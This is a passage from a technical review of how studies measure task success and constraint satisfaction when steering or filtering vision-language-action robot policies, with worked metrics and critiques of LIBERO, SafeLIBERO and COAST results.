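Buurmeijer and colleagues use "task success" in three ways. In their simulated tests of lift limits, it means completing the original LIBERO task. In the coffee mug test, it means grasping the mug by either the handle or the rim. In two further hardware tests, the robot has to choose a banana over a metal fork for a blender, and a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven. Success there means handling whichever object the robot chose, so a robot that picks up the fork succeeds at the task but violates the constraint. The researchers did not evaluate whether the robot then loaded the blender or the oven.

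These definitions are legitimate, but they support different claims. If a robot can still pick things up under steering, it has kept a basic skill, but it may not be able to finish the task. Every method in the mug, blender and oven tests had perfect task success under these definitions, so the measure was too easy to show whether some methods impaired task performance more than others.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use another measure in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They moved objects in LIBERO scenes and recorded a "reach" if the first object the gripper closed on was the one named in the instruction. The table applies three definitions to a robot that should put a banana in a blender.

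| What the robot does | Completes the task | Grasps some object | First grasps the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the fork in the blender | No | Yes | No |
| Picks up the banana and drops it on the table | No | Yes | Yes |
| Picks up the fork, puts it back, then puts the banana in the blender | Yes | Yes | No |

Success rates can differ greatly depending on whether success means reaching the right object or completing the task. When Zhang, Li and colleagues moved the objects in LIBERO-Spatial, the SmolVLA policy reached the right object in 88.8% of rollouts but never completed the task.

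### Measuring a constraint

The simplest measure is the constraint satisfaction rate, the share of rollouts in which the behaviour stayed within the user's limits. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, defines its complement, the safety violation rate, as the share of rollouts with at least one violation. A rate is enough for a choice between handle and rim, but when the constraint limits a quantity such as height, it doesn't measure how far or for how long the arm exceeded the limit.

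Suppose a user wants the arm to lift an object by no more than 10 cm while carrying it. A tester records the lift every half-second for ten seconds and gets these readings, in centimetres:

2, 4, 6, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 14, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 6, 4, 2

In one rollout, the arm stays below the limit except for one brief rise above it. In a second rollout, the arm rises through 3, 6 and 9 cm, stays at 11 cm for fourteen readings and comes down through 9, 6 and 3 cm.

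| Measure | Rollout with the bump | Rollout at 11 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Always within the limit? | No | No |
| Mean lift | 7.1 cm | 9.5 cm |
| 95th percentile | 8 cm | 11 cm |
| Maximum | 14 cm | 11 cm |
| Time above the limit | 0.5 s | 7 s |
| Area above the limit | 2 cm·s | 7 cm·s |
| Robustness (explained below) | −4 cm | −1 cm |

The 95th percentile is the nineteenth of the twenty readings, ordered from smallest to largest. The area is the sum of each reading's excess over 10 cm, multiplied by half a second. The first rollout's mean and 95th percentile were within the limit, but its maximum exceeded the limit by four times as much as the second rollout's. The second rollout was worse in duration and area. The right measure depends on the reason for the limit. If there is a shelf 12 cm above the object, the peak matters most, because only the arm in the first rollout hits it. If the air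 above 10 cm is hot, the time spent there may matter more.

Robustness comes from signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Each formula has a truth value and also a score ρ, which is positive when the behaviour meets the requirement with room to spare and negative when it breaks it. For "the lift h is always at most 10 cm", the score is the smallest margin at any time:

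ρ = minimum over t of (10 − hₜ)

For "the lift reaches at least 20 cm at some point", it is the best value at any time:

ρ = maximum over t of (hₜ − 20)

If a user sets two requirements, the lower of the two scores counts. To write an ordinary request as a formula, the tester also has to choose how to interpret it. "Lift it at least 20 cm" could mean that the object must reach that height once, or that it must stay at or above that height for as long as the arm carries it. Many rollouts would pass only the first version.

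Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, apply such formulas to recordings of ordinary LIBERO rollouts. They limit contact force to 200 newtons, the movement of objects that aren't part of the task to 5 mm, and the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees, among other things. Because these limits have different units, the researchers convert each violation into a severity between 0 and 1:

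severity = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / Δ)

Here Δ is the distance from the limit to a value regarded as severe, such as 400 newtons for contact force. A force of 201 newtons has a severity of 0.005, while 500 newtons has a severity of 1. A rollout's severity is that of its worst violation, however briefly it lasted.

A measure based on duration can also include near misses. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun et al., 2026) puts a warning zone in front of each limit. It counts the steps that the robot spends in the zone or beyond the limit, and adds up a penalty that grows as the robot goes deeper. With a 3 cm warning zone, the two rollouts above score similarly, at 7 and 8 seconds. In one of the paper's simulated rollouts, the arm spent about 40% of the time in the warning zone around a heat source but never crossed the limit, so a satisfaction rate would count the heat constraint as met.

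The duration of a violation can also mislead. Fan and colleagues found that excessive forces in LIBERO typically lasted a single step, a twentieth of a second, whereas an object the robot had pushed out of place usually stayed out of place. The duration of a displacement violation therefore depends mainly on how early in the rollout the robot pushed the object.

If the user gives only a direction, such as "move higher", there may be no limit to check. Häon and colleagues scored such instructions by the maximum height the arm reached. Babu and colleagues object that the arm may start the rollout near its highest point, and that the mean height depends heavily on how long the arm spends grasping near the table. They add the 95th percentile of height and the area above a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest heights the arm can reach.

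That area grows with the length of the rollout, so an arm stuck in the air can get a large score. In one of their tests, strong steering nearly quadrupled the area even though the mean height and the 95th percentile both fell, and the success rate dropped from 59% to 25%. A plausible explanation is that failed rollouts ran to the time limit. Dividing the area by the duration would remove this effect. Their "speed above threshold" has a similar name, but it is the largest excess over 20 cm per second, so a single fast step can determine it.

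The choice of threshold also affects all these measures. When Fan and colleagues lowered the force limit from 200 to 100 newtons and rescored the same LIBERO recordings, the average share of rollouts without a violation fell from 78% to 61%. With a limit of 500 newtons, it was 87%.

The other is the period during which the constraint applies. Buurmeijer and colleagues' lift limits apply only while the arm is carrying the object. If the robot never picks the object up, the statement "the lift never exceeded 10 cm during transport" is trivially true because there was no transport. If the tester counts that rollout as satisfying the constraint, a policy can improve its score by failing to grasp.

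### Counting both at once

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* recommends reporting the success rate next to any safety measure. But the two rates don't show how often the robot did what the user wanted. Suppose a steered policy succeeds in 90 of 100 rollouts and satisfies the constraint in 80. It does both in 80 rollouts if every failed rollout also violates the constraint, but in only 70 if none of them do.

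| Outcome | Faults coincide | Faults never coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Success, constraint satisfied | 80 | 70 |
| Success, constraint violated | 10 | 20 |
| Failure, constraint satisfied | 0 | 10 |
| Failure, constraint violated | 10 | 0 |

In general, if s is the success rate and c the satisfaction rate, the joint success rate j lies between

max(0, s + c − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(s, c)

The range of possible joint rates is narrow when either the success rate or the satisfaction rate is close to 100%. With Buurmeijer and colleagues' mug, every grasp succeeded, so the joint rate equals the satisfaction rate. If both rates are 50%, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

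Multiplying the rates, which would give 72% in the example, is right only if success and satisfaction are independent. Among the unsteered policies that Fan and colleagues tested, 58% of failed rollouts contained a violation, compared with 22% of successful ones, so failures and violations tended to occur together. Steering could reverse this in some tasks, where the rollouts that comply best with the request may be the ones that fail. For example, Babu and colleagues describe an arm that has to put a mug in a microwave but hits the top of the microwave when strongly steered to move higher.

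Fan and colleagues report the share of all rollouts that succeed but violate a constraint. Subtracting this share from the success rate gives the joint rate. The share can be misleading on its own because a policy that succeeds less often can have a lower share. OpenVLA has a share of 10.8% and π0.5 has 21.4%, but OpenVLA's joint rate is 69.4 − 10.8 = 58.6%, compared with 96.6 − 21.4 = 75.2% for π0.5. The satisfaction rate among successful rollouts can also be misleading, since a policy that succeeds once in 100 rollouts and satisfies the constraint that time would score 100%.

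Reporting all four outcomes avoids these problems. For OpenVLA-OFT, Lyu and colleagues report 42% safe successes, 6% unsafe successes, 37% safe failures and 15% unsafe failures. The policy therefore succeeded in 48% of rollouts and stayed safe in 79%. Those two totals alone would be consistent with a safe success rate anywhere from 27% to 48%.

### Trade-off curves

Most steering methods have an adjustable strength, and stronger steering often harms task performance more. A comparison at a single setting can therefore favour one method just because its strength was better chosen. Testers can avoid this by repeating the whole test at several strengths and plotting a trade-off curve of success rate against satisfaction rate, with one point for each strength. The table gives an invented example in which each cell lists success, satisfaction and joint success, in per cent.

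| Strength | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 95 / 20 / 19 | 95 / 20 / 19 |
| Low | 93 / 60 / 57 | 94 / 40 / 38 |
| Medium | 85 / 85 / 75 | 90 / 70 / 64 |
| High | 40 / 95 / 38 | 80 / 85 / 70 |

It is fairer to compare methods at settings where they satisfy the constraint equally often than at the same nominal strength, because "high" may not mean the same thing for both. For example, the α used to overwrite a neuron and COAST's β have no common unit. Method B looks far better than A at high strength and worse at medium strength, but when both satisfy the constraint 85% of the time, A succeeds in 85% of rollouts and B in 80%.

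Increasing the steering strength doesn't always produce more of the desired behaviour. Babu and colleagues tested constant strengths of 5, 10 and 20. On LIBERO-Goal, the area above the height threshold shrank with each increase, and at 20 the success rate was about half that of the unsteered policy. On a curve plotting task success against the desired behaviour, this would be a point that is worse on both axes.

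Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller has no strength setting, because it computes the size of each edit from the limit. A tester could vary the limit instead, for example from 12 cm down to 6 cm. The researchers did vary the strength of a simpler, fixed edit, but they measured only how the commanded movement changed. This shows whether the edit's effect is gradual, but not how much it reduces task success.

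### Side effects outside both rates

A steered robot can finish the task within the user's limits and still behave worse than before. For example, when a user asks for a low gripper, the arm may press on the table, and neither the height limit nor the success predicate would detect it. Simulators can report contact forces, but Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator computes contact only once per step and smooths out short impacts. The reported forces may therefore be more useful for comparing policies in the same simulator than for estimating real forces.

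Steering may also make the arm jerky, for instance if an edit switches on for one action chunk and off for the next. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. A tester can estimate it from four successive positions x, recorded at intervals of Δt:

jerk ≈ (xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) / Δt³

Dividing by Δt³ makes this estimate very sensitive to measurement errors. At 20 readings per second, an error of 1 mm in one position can change it by 24 m/s³, so recordings from a physical arm usually need smoothing first. Fan and colleagues compute a measure of smoothness but leave it out of their safety scores.

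Completion time is awkward to average because failed rollouts have none. Suppose an unsteered policy finishes two LIBERO-Spatial rollouts in 100 and 200 steps, and steering adds 25 steps to each. The first now takes 125 steps, and the second fails because it reaches the 220-step limit. The average time of the successful rollouts falls from 150 steps to 125, even though steering slowed the robot both times. A tester can avoid this misleading result by comparing times only for starting states from which both versions succeed, and reporting the extra failures separately.

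## Does steering towards a user's constraint preserve the task?

Whether steering preserves the task depends largely on what the user asks for. On a physical arm, steering often changed which object the robot picked up, or which part of a mug it grasped, and the robot kept grasping successfully. Steering has worked less well for requests to move higher or faster. In most of the LIBERO tests, edits weak enough to preserve the task barely changed the movement, while stronger edits ruined the task and often still failed to produce the requested movement. For limits on height or distance, it is hard to do better than a program that corrects the robot's commands.

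### Overwriting neurons without measuring success

In simulation, Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long. They hand-picked neurons whose words suggested fast or slow movement, in groups of 10 or 20, and held their activations at 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 20. They ran ten rollouts of every task for each combination. The gripper moved 27.73% farther per step with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones on average across the settings, and 148.54% farther in the most extreme setting.

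This figure compares two edits with each other, not with the unsteered policy, so the "fast" neurons may have sped the arm up or the "slow" ones may have held it back. Häon and colleagues also report effect sizes (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) that vary widely between settings, from −0.09 to 1.42. The negative value suggests that in at least one setting the "slow" neurons produced slightly more movement than the "fast" ones. Yet the paper reports p < 0.001 for every comparison. With 100 rollouts per setting, an effect as small as −0.09 would rarely be that significant, so the test may have counted each time step as a separate observation.

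They also tried neurons associated with "up", taken from the first half of the network's layers, the second half, or all of them. The average displacement was 0.007 with early neurons, 0.086 with late ones and 0.098 with both, so the late neurons seem to account for most of the effect. It is less clear that the arm went up, because the paper calls this movement "Y-displacement" and the vertical axis in LIBERO's simulator is normally z.

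Häon and colleagues used π0-FAST for the closed-loop penguin test on the physical arm. They ran ten rollouts each of the unsteered policy, the policy steered with "low" neurons, with "high" neurons and with six random neurons, and the unsteered policy with "low" or "high" added to its instruction. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and had more effect than the word "low" in the instruction. The "high" neurons and the random neurons made little difference. As a control, the random neurons suggest that an arbitrary edit doesn't lower the arm, but the researchers used the same random group throughout, so they tested only one such edit.

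In the open-loop speed test, where the arm never carried out the steered actions, steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest commanded movements, and steering the "fast" neurons again produced movements similar to the unsteered policy's. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy may already treat its normal movement as high and fast.

Häon and colleagues don't report a success rate for any of these tests, in simulation or on the robot. Beside the videos on their project page, they write that the steered robot "achieves the natural language task", but they give no counts. In the paper's appendix, they plot the gripper's height in ten "low" and ten "high" rollouts, from the moment the robot picks up the penguin until it releases it into the basket. This implies that all twenty plotted rollouts ended with the penguin in the basket. They don't say in the appendix whether they left out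 or repeated any that didn't.

### High success with little change in movement

Babu and colleagues did measure task success, and their results suggest that some of Häon and colleagues' stronger settings may have prevented the robot from completing its task. They used versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned for each of the four LIBERO suites and ran twenty rollouts of each of the forty tasks, or 800 per method. One set of tests steered the arm to move higher and another to move faster. The table averages their results over the four suites. "Constant" means the neurons' activations were held at one value throughout, "PID" is the feedback controller, and "trained" is the controller that learned from rewards.

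| Method | Success when steering height | Mean height | Success when steering speed | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 71.4% | 79.2 cm | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Constant, 5 | 70.8% | 79.1 cm | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Constant, 10 | 71.3% | 79.0 cm | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Constant, 20 | 27.4% | 75.6 cm | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID | 71.0% | 79.1 cm | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Trained | 73.9% | 78.7 cm | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

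Steering at a constant strength of 20 reduced the policy's success rate on LIBERO-Long from 58% to 10% for height and to 1.5% for speed. Häon and colleagues used the same suite, the same type of policy and strengths of up to 20, although they chose their neurons differently. Some of the extra movement they measured may therefore have come from an arm that was no longer doing its task.

The LIBERO averages don't support Babu and colleagues' view that strong constant steering produces the requested behaviour at the expense of the task, while feedback allows the robot to do both. At strength 20, the steered arm was lower on average than the unsteered arm in all four suites, and its mean speed fell in two of them. Its peak speed did rise in every suite. On LIBERO-Spatial, the largest excess over 20 cm per second rose from 3.6 to 6.2 cm per second. In the videos the researchers describe, the steered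 arm moved abruptly, dropped objects or knocked over things nearby. This fits the speed results, because an arm that lurches and then gets stuck can have a high peak speed and a low average speed.

Both feedback controllers kept the success rate, but they barely steered. The PID controller aimed for 30 cm per second, but the arm stayed at about 14. The largest increase in mean height from either controller in any suite was 0.6 cm, which a user who had asked for a higher path would not notice. That increase was on LIBERO-Goal, where the heights had a standard deviation of 5.3 cm. On LIBERO-Long, the trained controller lowered the arm by 2.8 cm.

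Babu and colleagues argue that a good controller should steer less strongly when the user's request conflicts with the task, but the results for their main example, the mug and the microwave, show no benefit. The unsteered policy, the best constant strength, the PID controller and the trained controller all succeeded in 50% of rollouts, with mean heights of 1.06 or 1.07 m. Another of their illustrations shows feedback keeping the arm higher while it puts a book in a desk caddy, but the arm's mean height over twenty rollouts was 1.16 m with every method, including no steering.

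For speed, the PID controller's published settings may explain why so little happened. Suppose the arm is moving at 14 cm per second. If the controller works in centimetres, the error is 16, and with the published gains the first steering strength is

4 × 16 + 0.5 × 16 = 72

which is far above the cap of 20. The controller should then behave like constant steering at 20, under which the robot almost never succeeded. If it works in metres, the error is 0.16. The strength then starts at 0.72 and reaches only about 2.2 by the twentieth step. Setting ten neurons to such small values probably changes very little, which would account for both the normal success rate and the normal speed.

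The results for height are harder to explain. In LIBERO-Goal, an arm that starts at 1.1 m has a target of 2.2 m. If it stays near the suite's average height of 1.06 m, the error remains at 1.14 m and the strength reaches the cap after about 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds. If the controller sums errors over only twenty steps, the horizon mentioned in the paper, the strength still climbs to about 16. Yet the PID controller succeeded in 79% of LIBERO-Goal rollouts, compared with 41% for constant steering at 20. The two methods may have edited different neurons, or the PID controller's pool, which came from words for opposite directions, may have contained neurons whose effects cancelled out.

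Feedback also wasn't necessary to preserve success when steering height. Constant strengths of 5 and 10 did as well as the PID controller. Babu and colleagues list the best constant strength for each task, and success at those strengths averages 75.6%, slightly more than the trained controller's 73.9%. Picking the best strength after seeing the results favors constant steering, but the trained controller had an advantage too, because it was trained separately for each task. The researchers also allowed 900 steps per rollout, or 45 seconds, while LIBERO's usual limits are 220 to 520 steps, so a policy slowed by steering would have had plenty of time to finish.

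The best evidence for feedback comes from a smaller set of pick-and-place tasks based on BridgeData V2, a dataset of real robot demonstrations. Babu and colleagues ran these tasks in another simulator, SimplerEnv.

| Method | Mean speed | Success when steering speed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 16.9 cm/s | 40.0% |
| Constant, 20 | 25.2 cm/s | 14.9% |
| PID | 18.9 cm/s | 45.8% |
| Trained | 21.4 cm/s | 48.9% |

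The trained controller made the arm 26% faster, and the robot succeeded more often. Constant steering made the arm 49% faster but severely impaired task performance, so there was a trade-off between the two. The paper doesn't give the number of rollouts or the spread for these results, so it's hard to judge how reliable they are.

It is also unclear how much of the trained controller's success is due to steering, because its reward included completing the task. The controller may simply have learned edits that help the robot succeed. Training a controller for success alone, with no reward for speed, would show how much of the gain comes from such edits. There is some evidence against this explanation, because the reward alone was not enough to improve success on LIBERO. When Babu and colleagues trained speed controllers from a random start instead of from the PID controller's behaviour, the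 average success rate was 71.0%, about the same as without steering.

### Limits on height and choices of grasp

Buurmeijer and colleagues gave the robot requirements that it either met or didn't, so they could measure compliance directly. In LIBERO, π0.5 had to carry objects without lifting them more than 0.10 m, or had to lift them at least 0.20 m. They compared their observer-based controller with prompting, overwriting neurons, rejection sampling and clipping, and conclude that it improved compliance while retaining task performance. For these two limits, however, they plot task success without stating the rates.

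A limit may make some loss of success unavoidable. A robot allowed to lift an object only 10 cm can't carry it over a 12 cm rim, whichever method enforces the limit. The unsteered success rate is therefore a slightly unfair standard. A better one is the success rate of a simple method that enforces the same limit, such as clipping.

Clipping did well on these limits because it acts directly on the commanded movement, so its effect doesn't depend on how the network represents height or on whether its later layers respond to an edit. It also reduces the upward movement without changing the sideways movement or the gripper command, so the robot can continue towards its goal along a lower path.

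Clipping needed a 4 cm margin to enforce a minimum height because the arm's speed is limited. Hu and colleagues use a model of the simulated arm in which the largest upward command raises the gripper at 20 cm per second, or 1 cm per step. An arm that is 4 cm too low therefore needs at least four steps to recover, however good the program is.

Clipping and the observer take less computing time than rejection sampling with many samples. If a call to the policy normally takes 100 milliseconds, drawing 100 samples increases that to almost 700. An arm that takes 20 commands a second would need about fourteen commands in that time, so it would have to pause or keep following an old plan. The observer adds only about 1% to the time of a call. Babu and colleagues measured 0.187 seconds per step for the unsteered OpenVLA, 0.202 with the PID controller (an 8% increase) and 0.209 with the trained controller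 (12%).

The observer's main advantage is with requests that are hard to write as rules about movement. The table shows how often the robot did what the user wanted when Buurmeijer and colleagues tested such requests. They used the wine bottle in LIBERO and the other objects on the DROID platform.

| Request | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the wine bottle in the requested way | 28% | 73% |
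| Take the mug by its handle | 14% | 74% |
| Choose the safe object for the blender or the oven | 52% and 48% | 100% in both |

The two choices of object were probably the easier requests, because without steering the robot picked the banana about as often as the fork, and the glass bowl about as often as the plastic one. With the mug, the unsteered robot usually grasped the rim. A small edit raised the number of handle grasps from 7 to 37 out of 50, but about a quarter of attempts still didn't meet the user's request.

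None of these edits reduced task success on the physical arm, but success only required grasping something. A mug hanging from its handle may tilt more easily than one held by the rim, and a full mug will spill if it tilts. Testing whether steering towards the handle preserves the task a user cares about would require the robot to carry a mug of coffee somewhere and put it down.

An earlier version of the paper reports tests on complete LIBERO tasks. Buurmeijer and colleagues ran ten rollouts of each LIBERO-Spatial task per method. They controlled whether the gripper was open or closed, whether the arm stayed above or below its starting height, and whether it moved faster or slower than the median speed in the training data. Gripper control worked almost every time, and the robot still completed the task in more than 90% of rollouts. Height control also worked almost every time, with what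 the researchers call a modest drop in task success. Speed control left task success almost unchanged.

These results are encouraging, but the height limits applied only to the first 15 steps (0.75 seconds) and the speed limits to the first 25 (1.25 seconds). The researchers kept them short so that the robot could still complete the task. The tests therefore show that π0.5 can recover from a brief disturbance at the start of a rollout, usually before it has touched anything, but keeping the arm low all the way to the plate is harder.

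In the same tests, the controller slowed the robot down reliably but was worse at speeding it up. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that the policy had seen too few fast demonstrations, and note that Häon and colleagues found the same asymmetry. But a lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because Häon and colleagues trained their policy on 40 slow, 40 medium and 40 fast demonstrations, and the "fast" neurons still had little effect. Perhaps the unsteered policy already moved about as fast as its training allowed. Babu and colleagues asked only for higher and faster movement, which may partly explain why they found so little change in LIBERO. Testing their controllers on lower or slower movement would help to settle this.

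### Correcting commands to avoid obstacles

Safety filters don't rely on the policy to follow the constraint, and they have been tested much more extensively. Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeLIBERO for their filter, AEGIS, because the arm rarely hits anything in the original LIBERO scenes. They took 16 tasks from the four suites and added everyday objects as obstacles, either close to the target or in the arm's path. They ran each method 50 times in each of the 32 resulting scenes, for 1,600 rollouts per method. A collision doesn't end the rollout, so the robot can hit an obstacle and still complete the task. The table shows their results for π0.5 with and without the filter.

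| Suite | No collision, unfiltered | No collision, filtered | Task success, unfiltered | Task success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

On average, the filter improved both compliance and success. Both can improve because a collision often harms the task too. Hu and colleagues report that the unfiltered arm knocked over obstacles, which then blocked its view of the target. Most user requests, such as keeping the gripper low or taking a mug by the handle, don't make the task easier for the policy, so the gain in success probably won't extend to them.

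Hu and colleagues don't report how often the robot both avoided a collision and completed the task, but their averages show that this joint rate improved with the filter. With the filter, it must be at least 67.5 + 68.9 − 100 = 36.4%. Without it, the rate can't be higher than 17.1%, the share of rollouts with no collision. For the long tasks, the averages don't show whether the joint rate improved, because it could be anywhere from 6.1% to 46.3% with the filter and anywhere up to 16.5% without it.

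With the filter, success on the long tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. In another set of tests, the researchers let the arm move but not turn the gripper. This restriction handicapped the unfiltered policy, and adding the filter raised success on the long tasks from 35.8% to 43.8%. With or without the restriction, the filtered robot completed fewer long tasks than the ordinary, unrestricted π0.5.

A filter that keeps the arm away from an obstacle may push it somewhere the policy has rarely been, such as unusually high above the table. Hu and colleagues observed that the policy sometimes behaved erratically there and never got back to its goal. Long tasks offer more chances for this to happen. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) makes the related criticism that AEGIS's filter can reject an unsafe movement but can't propose a better route, and that the penalty grows with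 every intervention. Activation edits carry a similar risk. Buurmeijer and colleagues expect their method to work only while the steered robot's observations still resemble those used to fit the observer.

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, tried to reduce this problem by putting the filter inside the policy's action generation. While π0.5 is turning noise into a chunk of ten actions, a program adds up the half-finished movements to predict the gripper's path. If the path comes too close to an obstacle, the program makes the smallest change to the chunk that satisfies

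Bⱼ ≥ (1 − γ) · Bⱼ₋₁

for all ten predicted positions. Here Bⱼ is the distance to the obstacle at position j, minus a safety margin. With γ = 0.25, an arm whose distance exceeds the margin by 8 cm must still exceed it by at least 6 cm at the next position. The policy then continues generating actions from the corrected path, so it can adjust the rest of the chunk to fit. The arm can begin its detour several steps early, whereas AEGIS checks only the next movement.

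On SafeLIBERO, this version avoided collisions in 82.8% of rollouts and succeeded in 81.6%, so it must have done both in at least 64.4%. English and colleagues compare this with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS, from the tests in which the gripper couldn't turn. The improvements they report, 6.3% and 19.8%, are relative, and equal 4.9 and 13.5 percentage points. Their program also got the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras, so some of the gain may come from better information about the scene.

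Even with exact positions, 17.2% of rollouts had a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions that remained with AEGIS mainly to perception errors, but those can't be the only cause if collisions also occur with exact positions. Both filters protect only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something. English and colleagues also treat every obstacle as a sphere, which fits a wine bottle badly. They detect collisions from where objects end up, so a touch that doesn't move anything may not count.

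Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a physical Franka arm, using the version of π0.5 released for the DROID platform, in two tasks with obstacles near the target or in the way. The arm hit the obstacles without the filter and avoided them with it, but the researchers show this in a video and give no counts. Fifty scored rollouts per method on the physical robot, as in the mug test, would make a much better comparison, especially if some of them used an activation edit to avoid the same obstacle.

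## Can steering raise the success rate or redirect the robot to another object?

COAST, the filter that Miao and colleagues fit to successful and failed rollouts, raised the average success rate in all their tests, though probably by less than reported. Editing the word that names an object reliably redirected a robot to another object. Copying in activations from another task mostly made the robot repeat that task's movements, even when the object was no longer there.

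### COAST in simulation

Miao and colleagues tested COAST on seven combinations of policy and simulated benchmark. The benchmarks were LIBERO-10, MetaWorld (45 short tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen whose layout, objects and lighting change with every rollout. The policies were π0.5, π0-FAST, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy, which turns noise into actions but has no vision-language model. On MetaWorld and LIBERO-10, they used partly trained policies because fully trained ones fail too rarely to provide examples of failure.

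The stated procedure was to fit the filter and choose its settings on 15 rollouts per task, then test it on 30 new ones. The researchers compared COAST with adding a single vector, adding a vector built from sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features, and fine-tuning. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and policy | Unsteered | Fine-tuning | Single vector | SAE vector | COAST, global | COAST, per-step |
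|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, π0.5 | 69% | −16 | +10 | +8 | +25 | +25 |
| MetaWorld, π0-FAST | 71% | +5 | 0 | +8 | +11 | +8 |
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 43% | −3 | +4 | +17 | +33 | +37 |
| LIBERO-10, π0-FAST | 62% | −3 | +10 | +15 | +23 | +23 |
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | 40% | −9 | +2 | +9 | +15 | +15 |
| RoboCasa, GR00T N1.5 | 59% | −9 | +3 | +10 | +16 | +12 |
| RoboCasa, Diffusion Policy | 32% | – | +4 | +10 | +13 | +14 |

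The better of the two COAST versions raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on average. The MetaWorld rows cover only ten tasks, but the researchers steered π0.5 in 26 MetaWorld tasks, and across all of them the per-step version raised success from 57% to 82%. The effect varied a lot between tasks. With the global version, success at assembly rose from 27% to 100%, but success at knocking a football into a goal rose only from 27% to 40%.

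On LIBERO-10, every task that the researchers steered with the per-step version improved:

| Task | π0.5, unsteered → steered | π0-FAST, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove, put a moka pot on it | 53 → 87% | 80 → 87% |
| Put a bowl in the bottom drawer | 40 → 80% | 67 → 93% |
| Put a mug in the microwave | 13 → 60% | 47 → 80% |
| Put two moka pots on the stove | 20 → 53% | 33 → 53% |
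| Put soup and cream cheese in a basket | 80 → 100% | 67 → 87% |
| Put soup and tomato sauce in a basket | 40 → 80% | 67 → 93% |
| Put cream cheese and butter in a basket | 60 → 93% | 100%, no failures to fit |
| Put two mugs on two plates | 7 → 60% | 60 → 87% |
| Put a mug on a plate and a pudding beside it | 53 → 87% | 73 → 93% |
| Put a book in a caddy | 67 → 100% | 60 → 87% |

The global version's gains in RoboCasa were mostly smaller:

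| Task | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the fridge | 20 → 47% | 67 → 93% | 43 → 56% |
| Set up a coffee mug | 13 → 33% | 20 → 27% | 13 → 23% |
| Open a drawer | 53 → 67% | 53 → 80% | 10 → 33% |
| Open a stand mixer | 67 → 73% | 60 → 80% | 63 → 83% |
| Move an object to the cabinet | 60 → 73% | 73 → 80% | 30 → 46% |
| Move an object to the stove | 33 → 53% | 73 → 87% | 10 → 13% |
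| Turn on a kettle | 33 → 40% | 67 → 80% | 56 → 60% |

The comparison with fine-tuning provides little evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the policy was fine-tuned on so few examples. The main text reports 15 rollouts per task and the appendix reports 30, but only the successful ones were used for training. For the two mugs, that would mean one or two examples. The more obvious alternative would be to finish training the policy, since the π0.5 used on LIBERO had completed only 2,000 of 30,000 training steps.

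The researchers also tried more settings for COAST than for the simpler steering methods, which gave them more chances to find a good one. On LIBERO, they tried four strengths of each added vector at one layer, but at least thirty combinations of layer, aperture and strength for each version of COAST.

### How much of the gain is real?

The paper is inconsistent about how many rollouts it used. It reports 30 new rollouts for each steered result, but elsewhere it lists the same GR00T results as the best of a search with 15 rollouts per setting. For all ten LIBERO tasks, π0.5's unsteered success rates match the counts from the 15 rollouts used for fitting. Its steered rates on these tasks are all multiples of 1/15, but with 30 rollouts, about half should have been odd multiples of 1/30, such as 17/30 (57%) or 19/30 (63%).

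When researchers test many steering settings with few rollouts each, the best result tends to be a lucky one. Suppose a policy completes a task 40% of the time and steering has no effect. If a researcher tries ten settings with 15 independent rollouts each, the best setting will succeed about 60% of the time on average, an apparent gain of 20 points. If the researcher then tested that setting on new rollouts, its success rate would average 40%.

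COAST's choice of directions probably accounts for at least part of the gain, rather than luck alone. Miao and colleagues also tried a filter that shrank random directions by the same amounts, and again reported the best setting for each task. With the random filter, average success fell by 2 points for GR00T on RoboCasa and by 3 points for π0.5 on MetaWorld. This evidence would be weaker if they tried far fewer settings for the random filter than for COAST.

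However, the random filter did surprisingly well on ten MetaWorld tasks listed in the paper, where the unsteered π0.5 did badly. Average success on these was 36% without steering, 61% with the random filter and 79% with COAST. On the other sixteen, the averages imply that the random filter lowered success from about 72% to 51%. One likely reason for this pattern is regression to the mean. If a task looks hard partly because the unsteered policy was unlucky in its 15 rollouts, almost any later test will look like an improvement. The same effect may partly explain why Miao and colleagues found that COAST helps most where the unsteered policy is weakest.

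They also report that a filter fitted to one task can help with another. Their table can't be right as labelled, because it lists a 67-point gain on the soup and cream cheese task, where the unsteered policy already succeeded 80% of the time. The figures would make sense if the researchers had subtracted the unsteered success rate of the task the filter was fitted to, in which case the true gain here would be only 7 points.

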